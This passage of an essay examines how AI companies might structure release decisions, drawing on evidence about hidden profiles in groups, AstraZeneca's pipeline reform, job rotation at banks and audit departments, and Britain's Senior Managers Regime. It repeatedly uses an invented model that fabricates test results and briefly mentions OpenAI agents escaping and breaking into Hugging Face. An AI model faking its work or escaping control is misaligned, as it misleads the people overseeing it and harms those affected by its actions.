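GAO also treated speed as a benefit, which makes its evidence harder to apply to safety. The gun team saved time and money by relaxing a requirement. A team at 3M, another of the companies, chose to sell a simpler dental material first because it could reach the market sooner. Both choices look reasonable, but a release group with the same powers could relax a safety requirement just as quickly, especially if most of its members gain from an early launch.

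### AstraZeneca and the decision to stop

Drug companies are a closer comparison because their project teams regularly decide whether to abandon a drug candidate. A candidate normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests whether people can take it safely, phase II checks for signs that it works, and phase III tests it on many more patients.

AstraZeneca reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that it had been stopping too few of them. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company had judged teams by the number of compounds they had in active testing, which gave them a reason to promote any candidate that met minimal standards. An unusually high share of candidates passed phase I, and then a disproportionate number failed in phase II. One project had seven back-up molecules in the same family, and all seven failed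 because of the same toxicology result.

In the later part of phase II, more than 40 percent of teams reported low confidence in their drug's biological target, the molecule in the body that it was meant to act on. Some of that doubt may be hindsight. But if teams had doubts at the time, the company had warnings that people had little reason to act on, since stopping a project would have lowered the team's score.

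In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge projects by five criteria, which *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The company also expected teams to explain how a drug should affect the disease, and it ran fewer projects. Morgan and colleagues at AstraZeneca published the results in 2018. According to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), the share of drug candidates that completed phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

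That is almost a fivefold improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused it, because the company changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence* mentions new methods for checking targets, modelling how the body handles a drug, choosing patients and assessing safety. *Practical considerations for creating a strategic and proactive clinical safety and pharmacovigilance* describes another project, prompted by problems in 2012, to reorganise AstraZeneca's patient-safety staff to support decisions about drugs. Any of these changes might have raised the success rate without better group discussion.

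The starting point was also unusually low, and a company that studies itself after a bad period will often do better in the next one regardless of what it changes. Attempting fewer difficult projects can raise its success rate too. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) pointed out that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argued that novel biology would be a better test.

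Timing is another difficulty. A drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human study to approval, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). Some of the drugs that completed phase III between 2012 and 2016 must therefore have entered human trials under the old rules. AstraZeneca could have produced much better evidence by introducing the new criteria in half of its research areas first and using the other half to estimate what would have happened without them.

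Schuhmacher and colleagues also compared 18 large drug companies over the years 2006 to 2022. Over the whole period, AstraZeneca won approval for 17 new drugs from 129 active ingredients, or 13.2 percent, slightly below the average of 14.3 percent. This doesn't contradict the reported improvement, because the figures cover the years both before and after the change and use a different measure.

The diagnosis is probably the most useful part of the case. The old teams could have pooled everything they knew and still pushed weak drugs forward, because the company rewarded them for it. After the change, the inflated phase I success rate came down, as one would expect if teams had started stopping projects earlier. An AI company that judges its release group by how many models it launches on time would give it much the same incentive that AstraZeneca's old teams had.

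### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The guidelines permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

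Nominally, this was a cross-functional decision that included an ethics specialist, but it produced a rule that the company disowned as soon as outsiders saw it. A hidden profile, in which group members each hold different pieces of the relevant information, is a poor explanation because the problematic passage was in the document that all of them approved.

Perhaps nobody felt responsible for the whole document. Lawyers may have read it for legal risk and engineers for whether they could implement the rules, each assuming that someone else had considered whether the rules were right. Suppose a single careful reviewer has a 50 percent chance of catching a bad passage. If four reviewers rely on one another and each has only a 10 percent chance, they will all miss it 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so the larger group does worse than the single reviewer.

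It is also possible that someone objected and lost the argument, or that the approvers discussed the passage and thought it acceptable. Reuters' account doesn't show whether they met to discuss it or signed in turn. One failure also doesn't show how well Meta's process worked in general, since a bad rule that the reviewers had caught would never have made the news. But the case shows that a list of the departments that approved something is weak evidence that anyone examined it properly.

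### Authority, dissent and size

The teams that GAO found effective had authority over their products, and a group that makes release decisions needs the power to delay a release. Without that power, the group can still pool what its members know, but it must then summarise the result for whoever decides, and the 11 fabricated results may again be reduced to a line on a slide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in this position because it makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

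Giving a group authority over a decision does not necessarily give its safety member any. In 25 of Stasser and Titus's groups, three students began by favouring one candidate and the fourth favoured another. None of these groups chose the fourth student's candidate. A head of safety who has one vote among four might do no better, even if she has the best evidence. A company could instead let her objection hold up a release until the others answer it in writing, or until a more senior person overrules it.

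She also needs allies who understand the finding. In the experiment, seven groups whose information was scattered among members chose the best candidate, and in each at least two members had favoured him from the start. This suggests that she should bring a second person who has read the transcripts, ideally someone from engineering.

Disagreement by itself is less useful. Stasser and Titus set up some groups whose members initially split between candidates B and C, expecting the conflict to make students look harder at the facts, but these groups chose A no more often than groups that mostly favoured B. Similarly, two executives who disagree about a launch date are unlikely to discover that the model fakes its work.

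Companies sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preference. In experiments, groups with a devil's advocate have made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but they also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, because an appointed critic can only argue from facts she knows. In the example above, a devil's advocate from the finance department would know none of the six reasons to wait.

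It would be better to require every member to raise the strongest objection from their own area of knowledge. The head of product would have to give the strongest product reason against release, even if he favoured releasing the model. If only he knew that the largest customers didn't need the model for another month, he would have to say so. Objecting should also seem less disloyal, because everyone has to do it.

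Adding people makes hidden profiles harder to solve. If everyone in a group knows a fact and each person has a 40 percent chance of mentioning it, it comes up 78 percent of the time in a group of three and 98 percent of the time in a group of eight. A larger group doesn't raise the chance that someone mentions a fact only they know, and it leaves them less time to speak. Experiments have found that groups of four decide more accurately than groups of eight.

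But a group that leaves someone out loses what only that person knows. In the example, a group without the head of engineering still has four reasons to wait against three to release. If the head of product is missing too, only two reasons to wait remain, and the head of safety will favour release however carefully she thinks about it. The 3M team had a leader and eight kinds of specialist, including a dentist, a chemist and an expert on regulation. DaimlerChrysler divided its hundreds of minivan engineers into smaller teams, including one just for the door. A release group could likewise stay small by including only people who know something the others don't, and asking everyone else for their facts in writing before it meets.

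## What does moving people between specialist work and management achieve?

A release group can stay small if some of its members know more than one job, and rotating staff between safety research and management is one way to train such people.

Companies rotate staff for several reasons that are easy to confuse. A person who changes posts brings knowledge that nobody has written down. People who have done each other's jobs may trust each other more and use the same words for the same things. Whoever takes over a post may also find out what the previous holder hid. A researcher who spends a year in product brings her knowledge there and may win some trust, but her move won't reveal anything hidden in her old department unless someone new takes over her work.

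### Knowledge and trust

*More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021) combines 56 studies covering 284,086 people. It distinguishes task rotation, in which people alternate between tasks within one job, from job rotation, in which people move to another function or department without a change in pay or rank. Across both kinds, rotation correlated with a more flexible workforce (0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and with more successful careers (0.31). The correlations with individual performance (0.13) and with productivity were much weaker. At 0.13, rotation accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences in performance (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

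Job rotation was more closely related to learning and organisational performance than task rotation was, which is mildly encouraging for moves between safety and product. But the links with organisational performance were stronger when researchers measured it by people's opinions than when they used objective measures. Companies may also rotate people they already plan to promote, in which case rotation would be correlated with career success even if nobody learned anything from it. None of these outcomes is a close measure of whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

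Mlekus and Maier suggest that rotation spreads tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully put into words. Large Japanese manufacturers have long relied on this, often moving engineers with a product from research to development and then production. In the invented case, the researcher could sit with the engineers during the two-week repair. After reading hundreds of transcripts, she may recognise a fabricated result that the automatic checks miss, even if she can't write down a rule for it. By working with her, the engineers may learn to recognise such results too.

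The US armed forces use rotation more to build trust and a common language. Under the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, officers normally need a joint-duty posting, in which they work with the other services, before they can become generals or admirals. Before the Act, ambitious officers tended to avoid these postings because their own service controlled their promotion and gave them little credit for time spent elsewhere.

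An AI company could copy the rule by requiring anyone who leads a model release to have spent a year in safety research. The posting would then attract ambitious people, not just those the product team could spare. But ambitious people also consider how the reports they write will affect their careers.

### What a successor can find out

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008). The records covered 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms from December 1997 to December 2004, though most of the analysis stops in 2001. Each firm had one officer, who recommended how much to lend it and rated each month how likely it was to repay. When a borrower got into trouble, the officer therefore had to report on the results of her own advice.

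The bank recommended that no officer keep the same borrower for more than three years, which made handovers fairly predictable. The chance that a borrower would change officers in any given month was below 5 percent for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15 percent as the third anniversary approached. Of the officer-borrower pairings that lasted 34 months, 58 percent ended within the next three months.

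A worse rating could mean that the officer had become more honest or that the firm's finances were worse. To tell these apart, Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with the ones other banks gave the same firm in the same month, using a public register at Argentina's central bank. The scale ran from 1 (safest) to 5, and officers could use their own judgement only between 1 and 3. If the ratings reflected the risk of default, firms rated 2 should have defaulted more often than firms rated 1, after accounting for the other banks' ratings.

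| Time with the same officer | Monthly chance of a handover | Extra defaults among firms rated 2, compared with firms rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | Below 5% | 20 percentage points |
| End of year 2 | Below 5% | None |
| End of year 3 | Above 15% | 28 percentage points |

During the first two years, officers' ratings became more favorable than those of other banks, until a rating of 1 meant the same as a rating of 2. In the third year, officers downgraded firms, mainly those more likely to default later, and the ratings became useful again.

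Hertzberg and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The firms had not become easier to predict, because a computer program that rated them from financial statements and payment records, without officers' opinions, was no more or less accurate as the handover approached. Officers who expected to lose a firm but kept it had improved their ratings just as much as the rest, so expecting a successor was enough. Growing familiarity with a firm did not explain the pattern either, because it should have improved ratings steadily, and these officers' ratings got worse for a year before getting better.

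The published article, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), reports that the bank's lending decisions also became more sensitive to the better information officers gave it. In the third year, the bank lent these firms more on average, presumably because it could now tell good borrowers from bad ones.

### The gain from keeping quiet

A simple model explains the officers' behaviour. Suppose a person gains b by hiding bad news, someone discovers it with probability p, and discovery costs her c. Hiding it pays if

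b > p × c

Expecting a successor raises p, because that person will assess the same borrower afresh and has no reason to protect earlier decisions.

The bank's records give rough values for the other two terms. Hertzberg and colleagues could not see officers' pay, so they used the number of firms an officer managed as a sign of how highly the bank rated her. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. Keeping quiet avoided that loss, so let b be 15. When a successor exposed the problem, the loss was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. If it was four times as large, c is 60, and hiding the problem benefits the officer only if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. Across all the estimates, this break-even chance ranges from 20 to 50 percent.

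An officer also has less to gain from hiding a problem as the handover approaches, because the problem has less time to go away on its own. Only 37 percent of the firms rated 2 defaulted within a year, so an officer could reasonably wait if the handover was two years away, but not if it was two months away.

The new officers could be honest about a firm because downgrading it in their first six months with it did not hurt their careers. They rarely needed to, since downgrades were about ten times as common before the expected handover as after it. The oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as a handover approached. Their reputations were presumably settled, and bad news seemed to do their careers little harm.

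In the invented case, suppose the head of product had approved the previous model, which faked 4 results in 200. If he expects to stay in the post for years, he has some reason to call the new model's 11 faked results a minor reliability issue, because treating them as serious would cast doubt on his earlier approval. If someone else takes over in the spring, she can reopen both cases without damaging her own record, so he may prefer to raise them himself first.

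But the bank replaced one loan officer with another, rather than moving anyone between specialist work and management. A company that wants to uncover hidden problems should therefore periodically change who is responsible for a model's safeguards or its release. This doesn't require moving researchers into management. The effect also depends on people reporting on their own work. A researcher who tests a model that others built has less to hide than a loan officer did, unless she also designed the safeguard that failed.

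### When the successor can't check

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that a similar three-year rule at a state-owned Indian bank made lending worse. The bank's officers lent to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so the officers had to judge whether a borrower was honest and had friends who would help in a bad year. Economists call such knowledge soft information because other people can't easily verify it. The loans were due in a single payment after twelve months, so many that an officer made in her last year fell due under her successor.

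Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month. If a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had been slow to collect, so neither had much reason to put effort into it. In the model's terms, the successor saw that something had gone wrong, but the cost c no longer fell on the person responsible.

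To test whether loans did worse after a handover only because the new officer needed time to learn or the farmer had lost a familiar contact, Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans whose officer stayed past the planned handover. These loans also did worse, which suggests that officers had taken less care over loans they expected to leave behind. Where hard information existed, rotation had the same good effect as in Argentina. Officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to anyone who had defaulted before, since a successor could see the default in the bank's records.

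AI companies have both kinds of information. The 11 transcripts are hard information if the company keeps them with the exact model version and test settings. A researcher's sense that a model has become evasive is soft information, and is likely to be lost when she leaves. Before a handover, a company should therefore save the raw results and list every open finding, along with who decided it could wait.

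The timing of a move also matters. A release manager who will move on in two months is in a similar position to the officer with a crop loan, because the consequences of her last launch will probably appear after someone else has taken over. Among the Indian loans that changed hands, those left by officers who completed their scheduled term defaulted more than those left by officers whom the bank moved early. This comparison is weaker evidence because the bank's reasons for the early moves are mostly unknown, but it is consistent with people planning around a known departure date.

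### When the checker hopes to join management

Internal auditors check their own company's accounts and controls, which makes them a closer parallel to safety researchers than loan officers are. Many don't expect to stay auditors. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function*, noted that over half of companies with an internal audit department use it as a training ground. These companies hire auditors to move them into management later, or give existing staff a short spell in audit before promoting them.

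Unlike the loan officers at the Argentine bank, who feared what a successor would find, these auditors hope for a job from the managers they are checking. That hope adds to b, the gain from keeping quiet. A successor who wants the same promotion may not raise p by much.

Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. They then tested what they heard against company data and found that companies that rotated internal auditors into management had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. Messier and colleagues found that outside auditors charged such companies higher fees. In an experiment, outside auditors considered internal auditors at these companies less objective, though no less competent.

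Companies that rotate their auditors may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts, so these comparisons can't prove that rotation was the cause. Experiments are better at showing cause. Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors to respond to managers who wanted to count revenue aggressively. Those who expected to become senior managers were more likely to side with the managers. Giving the audit committee more power made the auditors even less objective, the opposite of what most reformers would expect. Perhaps the auditors assumed that a strong committee would catch the problem.

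Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. When internal audit was not a training ground for future managers, risk assessments did not differ significantly between auditors who reported to management and those who reported to the committee. When it was, those who reported to management assessed the risks as management would have liked. A career path into management therefore seems to make the reporting line matter more. The auditors' recommendations were harder to explain, because they were more favourable when given to the committee than when given to management.

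The practice may also give specialists more influence. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, surveyed 355 heads of internal audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors on their way into management. Two experiments, mostly with experienced executives, confirmed this, mainly because the executives thought these auditors had more natural ability. Trust built on shared experience would be a better reason, but either might lead managers to consider a safety finding.

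A researcher headed for management may report fewer problems but persuade leaders more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a career safety researcher reports 90 percent of serious problems and leaders act on 40 percent of her reports, so they act on 36 percent of all serious problems. If a researcher on the management track reports 70 percent and leaders act on 60 percent of her reports, they act on 42 percent of the problems. If she reports only half and leaders still act on 60 percent of her reports, the figure falls to 30 percent. She is also likely to leave out the problems leaders least want to hear about, and in an AI company those may be the ones that matter most.

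### Protecting the checker's judgement

The *Ethics and Professionalism Acknowledgement* from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's standards, states that auditors must not assess specific activities for which they used to be responsible. Under the standards, their objectivity is presumed to be impaired for at least 12 months. Under the same rule at an AI company, an engineer who moved from post-training into safety would spend her first year testing models she had not helped to build.

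The rule covers the job an auditor came from, but the experiments suggest that the job she is going to is at least as much of a problem. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks, and potential rewards, of rotating chief audit executives* (2018), Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, asked how objective an audit chief can be when the people she audits will decide on her next post. He and two other specialists recommended that an audit chief report to the audit committee and have an experienced team. They also advised against setting an end date, and recommended telling her that she will probably move at some point, but not when or where. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards from the IIA, including asking the committee to look especially closely at the area she expects to return to.

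In Argentina, a known handover date made loan officers more honest because they expected someone to check their work soon. The advice about end dates addresses a different concern, which is that an audit chief who knows her end date also knows she will soon need a job. A company can keep the expectation of being checked by announcing that a successor may take over at any time, while someone outside the product team decides where the outgoing person goes next. Hertzberg and colleagues similarly suggested that a bank could choose handovers at random and make fewer of them, since expecting a successor was enough to improve reporting.

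Christ and colleagues found that consistent leadership or supervision of internal audit reduced the harm from rotation, as did oversight by the audit committee and by management. For an AI company, this suggests keeping a permanent head of safety while more junior people rotate.

Newcomers can also overstate problems. Bonnie Hancock, a specialist in risk management at North Carolina State University, told the Journal of Accountancy that a new audit chief may exaggerate a minor issue to impress the board. She had seen this more often than audit chiefs losing interest near the end of a posting. A product manager on a one-year rotation on a safety team might similarly exaggerate the importance of the first odd transcript she reads.

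It would probably be best for staff who join safety research temporarily to learn the work without judging the models. They could run tests and read transcripts beside permanent researchers, who would sign the findings. The temporary staff would still bring back what they had learned, and the assessment of a model would not depend on someone who hopes to sell it the following year.

### What AI companies do

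No frontier AI company has published a formal scheme for rotating people between safety research and management. Staff may well move informally, and research fellowships bring outsiders in for a few months, but neither is a planned exchange with a fixed term. Most of the publicly visible movement is in one direction.

Some researchers hold posts that involve safety decisions. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, is both its chief science officer and the officer responsible for its safety framework. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads its council on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people at most mental tasks). Both can presumably read a set of transcripts themselves, so they need less explanation of a finding than most executives would.

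But their appointments can't have the same effect as the Argentine bank's rule, because neither man has a published date on which someone else takes over. If either made a poor judgement about a model two years ago, he may still be the one who evaluates that judgement. As founders, they also have more at stake in their companies' success than a hired manager, and, like the loan officers, they are partly reporting on their own work. A fixed term for the safety office alone would bring in a successor without changing the scientific post. But the company would lose some experience, and there may be few people qualified to take over.

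Paul Christiano has come closer to a round trip. He led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 for research outside the company and later a US government post, and joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He understands the research and doesn't depend on the product team for his next job. But OpenAI was much smaller and its models much weaker when he left, so he needs current staff to tell him where findings now get stuck.

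Other researchers have left companies for organisations that check them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, one of the organisations that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. Benton argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026).

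When people leave a company, it loses their knowledge of which tests to run and whom to tell about the results. Those who leave are probably among the more worried, so the remaining staff may be less inclined to object. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic were terrified by the risks, which suggests that plenty of worried people are still there, but he is describing people he knows.

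In return, METR gains staff who know how a company works from the inside and where it might overlook a problem. That could affect company leaders the way an expected successor affected loan officers, by making it more likely that someone will find what they left out. This works only if the evaluators have enough access. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had six days and a limited set of records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that independent auditors have the same access to frontier models as employees, which would bring them much closer to a real successor's position.

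Engels's two offers show how easily a good researcher can get a job at a company whose models he might otherwise be checking. An evaluator who wanted such a job would be in much the same position as an auditor hoping for promotion. METR could also apply the auditors' rule to people who have just joined. Until the autumn of 2027, that would keep Benton away from the Anthropic models he worked on, and by then much of what he knows about the company will be out of date.

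## Does naming the person responsible improve decisions?

Rotation improved bank officers' work only where the bank could later tell whose judgement was at fault. A company that rotates its people or decides in groups therefore needs to record who was responsible for each decision.

A company can attribute decisions in several ways. The simplest is to name the decider. At the invented company, for example, everyone might know that the head of product decides when the software-repair model launches. A signature certifying readiness commits the signer to a specific claim, such as that the model has passed its safety tests. A written statement of duties assigns responsibility for an area, such as monitoring models in use, even when no decision is pending. A decision record sets out the evidence for one decision and any objections to it.

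A company can have one of these without the others. The head of product could sign for the release without opening the 11 transcripts, and a careful list of objections is not much use if nobody knows who overruled them.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of experiments on when this expectation weakens people's biases, strengthens them or makes no difference. People thought hardest and most self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to someone whose views they did not know. It also helped if that person was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a conclusion than about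 what it was.

Accountability can make decisions worse under other conditions. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to adopt that view instead of thinking the question through. People who learn only after making a decision that they must answer for it mostly look for reasons why they were right. Accountable people may also give more weight to irrelevant facts, perhaps because they don't want to seem to have overlooked anything.

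Suppose the head of product learns a week before the launch that he must sign for it. He has already promised the date and knows the chief executive wants to keep it, so having to sign will probably just make him better at defending the release. He would have had more reason to read the transcripts if, before testing began, the company had named him as the person responsible and told him that a board member he hardly knew would ask how he had weighed the failures.

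Company staff may be more prone to conformity than the usual laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. The same could happen to a release manager, who usually answers to people with strong feelings about the launch date.

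### Judging the process or the result

A company can hold people accountable for how they make a decision or for its results. Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students put marketing money into one of two products, told them that product was selling badly, and then let them divide more money between the two. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less new money into the failing product than students who expected to be judged on the results. People who answer for results seem to find it harder to admit that an earlier choice was wrong.

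In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, and those accountable for both showed some of each benefit.

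Forecasters make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, but a company releases only a few major models a year. Suppose that 5 percent of a careful decider's releases go badly, and 15 percent of a careless one's. After five releases, the careless decider still has a 44 percent chance of a clean record (0.85⁵), while the careful one has a 23 percent chance of at least one bad release (1 − 0.95⁵). Judging by results alone would often reward the wrong person, so a company should mainly judge how people decided. It should still compare their reasons with what happened later, because otherwise people may learn to give reasons that sound good but don't predict results.

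### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has applied named responsibility across its financial industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave. The regime began with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, according to the FCA (2020), and by the end of 2019 it also covered 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms.

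The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's first years. A firm's most senior decision-makers needed a regulator's approval before taking up their posts. Each had a statement of responsibilities, and the firm kept a map showing how these fitted together. Some responsibilities came with the post; for example, the chief of operations answered for internal operations and technology. Firms also had to assign an owner to each responsibility on a separate list, which included whistleblowing and outsourcing. Below the senior managers, firms certified every year that staff who could do serious harm were fit for their jobs. Minimum conduct rules applied more widely.

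Some AI companies already name an officer for parts of their safety frameworks, and EU and Californian rules press them to allocate responsibility. A British-style statement of responsibilities would cover everyday operations as well as releases, and might make one executive responsible for restarting a test after a security incident. OpenAI has not said who approved such a restart in July 2026, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A statement would at least have shown which executive was responsible by default.

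Senior managers have a duty to take reasonable steps, but they are not liable for everything that goes wrong in their areas. Regulators judge those steps in light of the firm's size and complexity. If a manager delegated the work, regulators consider whether she arranged, managed and monitored the delegation properly. This is close to accountability for process, and it makes ignorance a weak excuse, because failing to ask can itself breach the duty.

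In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for overseeing the supplier. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but that confirmation relied partly on what its subcontractors expected to have ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to check the supplier's readiness, and fined him £81,620 in 2023. In an AI company, an engineer's note that a repair to a model "should be done by launch" would be the same kind of assurance.

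Other executives at TSB had supported the move, so the case also raises the worry that named responsibility produces scapegoats. The risk is greatest when a company names someone who couldn't have said no. If the head of safety signs for a launch the chief executive has already decided on, the head of safety takes the blame for the chief executive's choice. The signer should be whoever has the power to delay the launch, and the record should include anyone who overruled or pressured them.

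### What firms told their regulator

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation, and 120 replied. Among senior managers, 94 percent thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83 percent saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. In a separate survey, about 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

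The PRA was asking firms about its own rules, and it acknowledged that this called for caution. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the sample was less than a tenth of about 1,500 financial institutions. The more specific answers are probably more reliable, because they varied. Of the firms surveyed, 94 percent said handovers between senior staff had improved and 79 percent said board responsibilities had become clearer, but only 47 percent said whistleblowing procedures had improved. Writing down people's duties seems to help a successor find out what she has taken over, but it may do less to help a junior employee report bad news.

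A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is better evidence because the respondents weren't answering their regulator. The share who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. The rise is modest, and the 2019 survey covered a wider set of employees.

Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought that risk aversion in the industry had increased, and some blamed unclear expectations about documentation. An invented example shows how naming the person responsible can make decisions more risk-averse. Suppose a company has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 from a release and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. On average it gains 4.5 (9.5 − 5), so the company would want to go ahead. The named decider personally gains 1 if the release goes well and loses 40 if it goes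 badly, an average loss of 1.05 (0.95 − 2), so she blocks it.

Now suppose the company judges whether she took reasonable steps and, if she did, she loses only 5 after a bad result. Approving the release gains her 0.7 on average (0.95 − 0.25), so she approves it. She still risks losing 40 if she skips the checks, which gives her a reason to do them.

Extra caution may be justified, though, because the company's figure of 100 leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. With a frontier model, that harm could be the largest part of the total. If a decider is somewhat more cautious than her employer would like, her decision may be closer to what everyone else would choose.

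### Few penalties

Regulators have seldom punished senior managers. The FCA closed 32 investigations into them from January 2022 to late 2024, according to its own figures. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the suspected breaches of the regime during the investigation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) reported that FCA chair Ashley Alder had told a House of Lords committee that enforcement staff used to investigate nearly every case that came in. The low rate of penalties may therefore partly reflect poor selection of cases.

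By July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules, according to the compliance firm Ocorian. These had led to eight fines, six of them with bans. Ocorian also cites a survey in which 57 percent of respondents said the regime had made it easier to hold staff to account, a less positive result than the PRA's.

Firms also report few of their leaders. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications of disciplinary action against senior managers, out of some 7,850 senior manager posts. McNulty wrote in *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low* that firms reported more than 15,000 incidents of misconduct to the FCA in three years, of which 96 concerned senior leaders. A low number is partly to be expected because senior leaders are a small share of all staff, but people may also be reluctant to report someone who can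 affect their careers.

In the earlier model's terms, the chance of discovery and punishment (p) is low, but the regime might still deter misconduct if the cost (c) is high enough. An investigation can affect someone's career for years. The law firm Ashurst calculated that the 101 FCA investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, regulators have acknowledged that the regime worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That is hard to verify because nobody can count the bad decisions that managers avoided.

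Several of the cases concern concealment rather than poor judgement. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes regulators' growing willingness to act against senior managers who fail to disclose important information. Fuenmayor was the only person at his bank who knew the full facts about two overseas matters. Managers who report an honest mistake to the regulator probably have less to fear than many of them think.

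### Keeping the names and cutting the paperwork

In 2025 the UK government and regulators set out to halve the burden of the Senior Managers & Certification Regime. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to notify the FCA of changes to statements of responsibilities, according to the National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). In the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers promised to repeal the detailed legal provisions on these statements and remove annual certification from the law. Several respondents to the government's consultation had complained that the certificate had become a formality.

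On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to end certification. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that firms' annual compliance costs, now £434.5 million, would fall by about 53 percent. Firms would stop sending revised statements of responsibilities to the regulators but would still have to keep them up to date. For some senior posts, including head of internal audit, firms would notify the regulators instead of seeking their approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027.

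A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that the managers concerned would keep the duty of responsibility and stay under the conduct rules. The FCA also proposes to abolish two catch-all posts, which the regulators think firms overused, naming too many people as a result. After ten years, the regulators still think it worthwhile to hold a limited number of senior people responsible, but not to have firms renew certificates every year for the people below them. The proposals reflect ministers' wish for growth as well as the evidence, and the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) notes that the regulators accept that some changes may increase risk.

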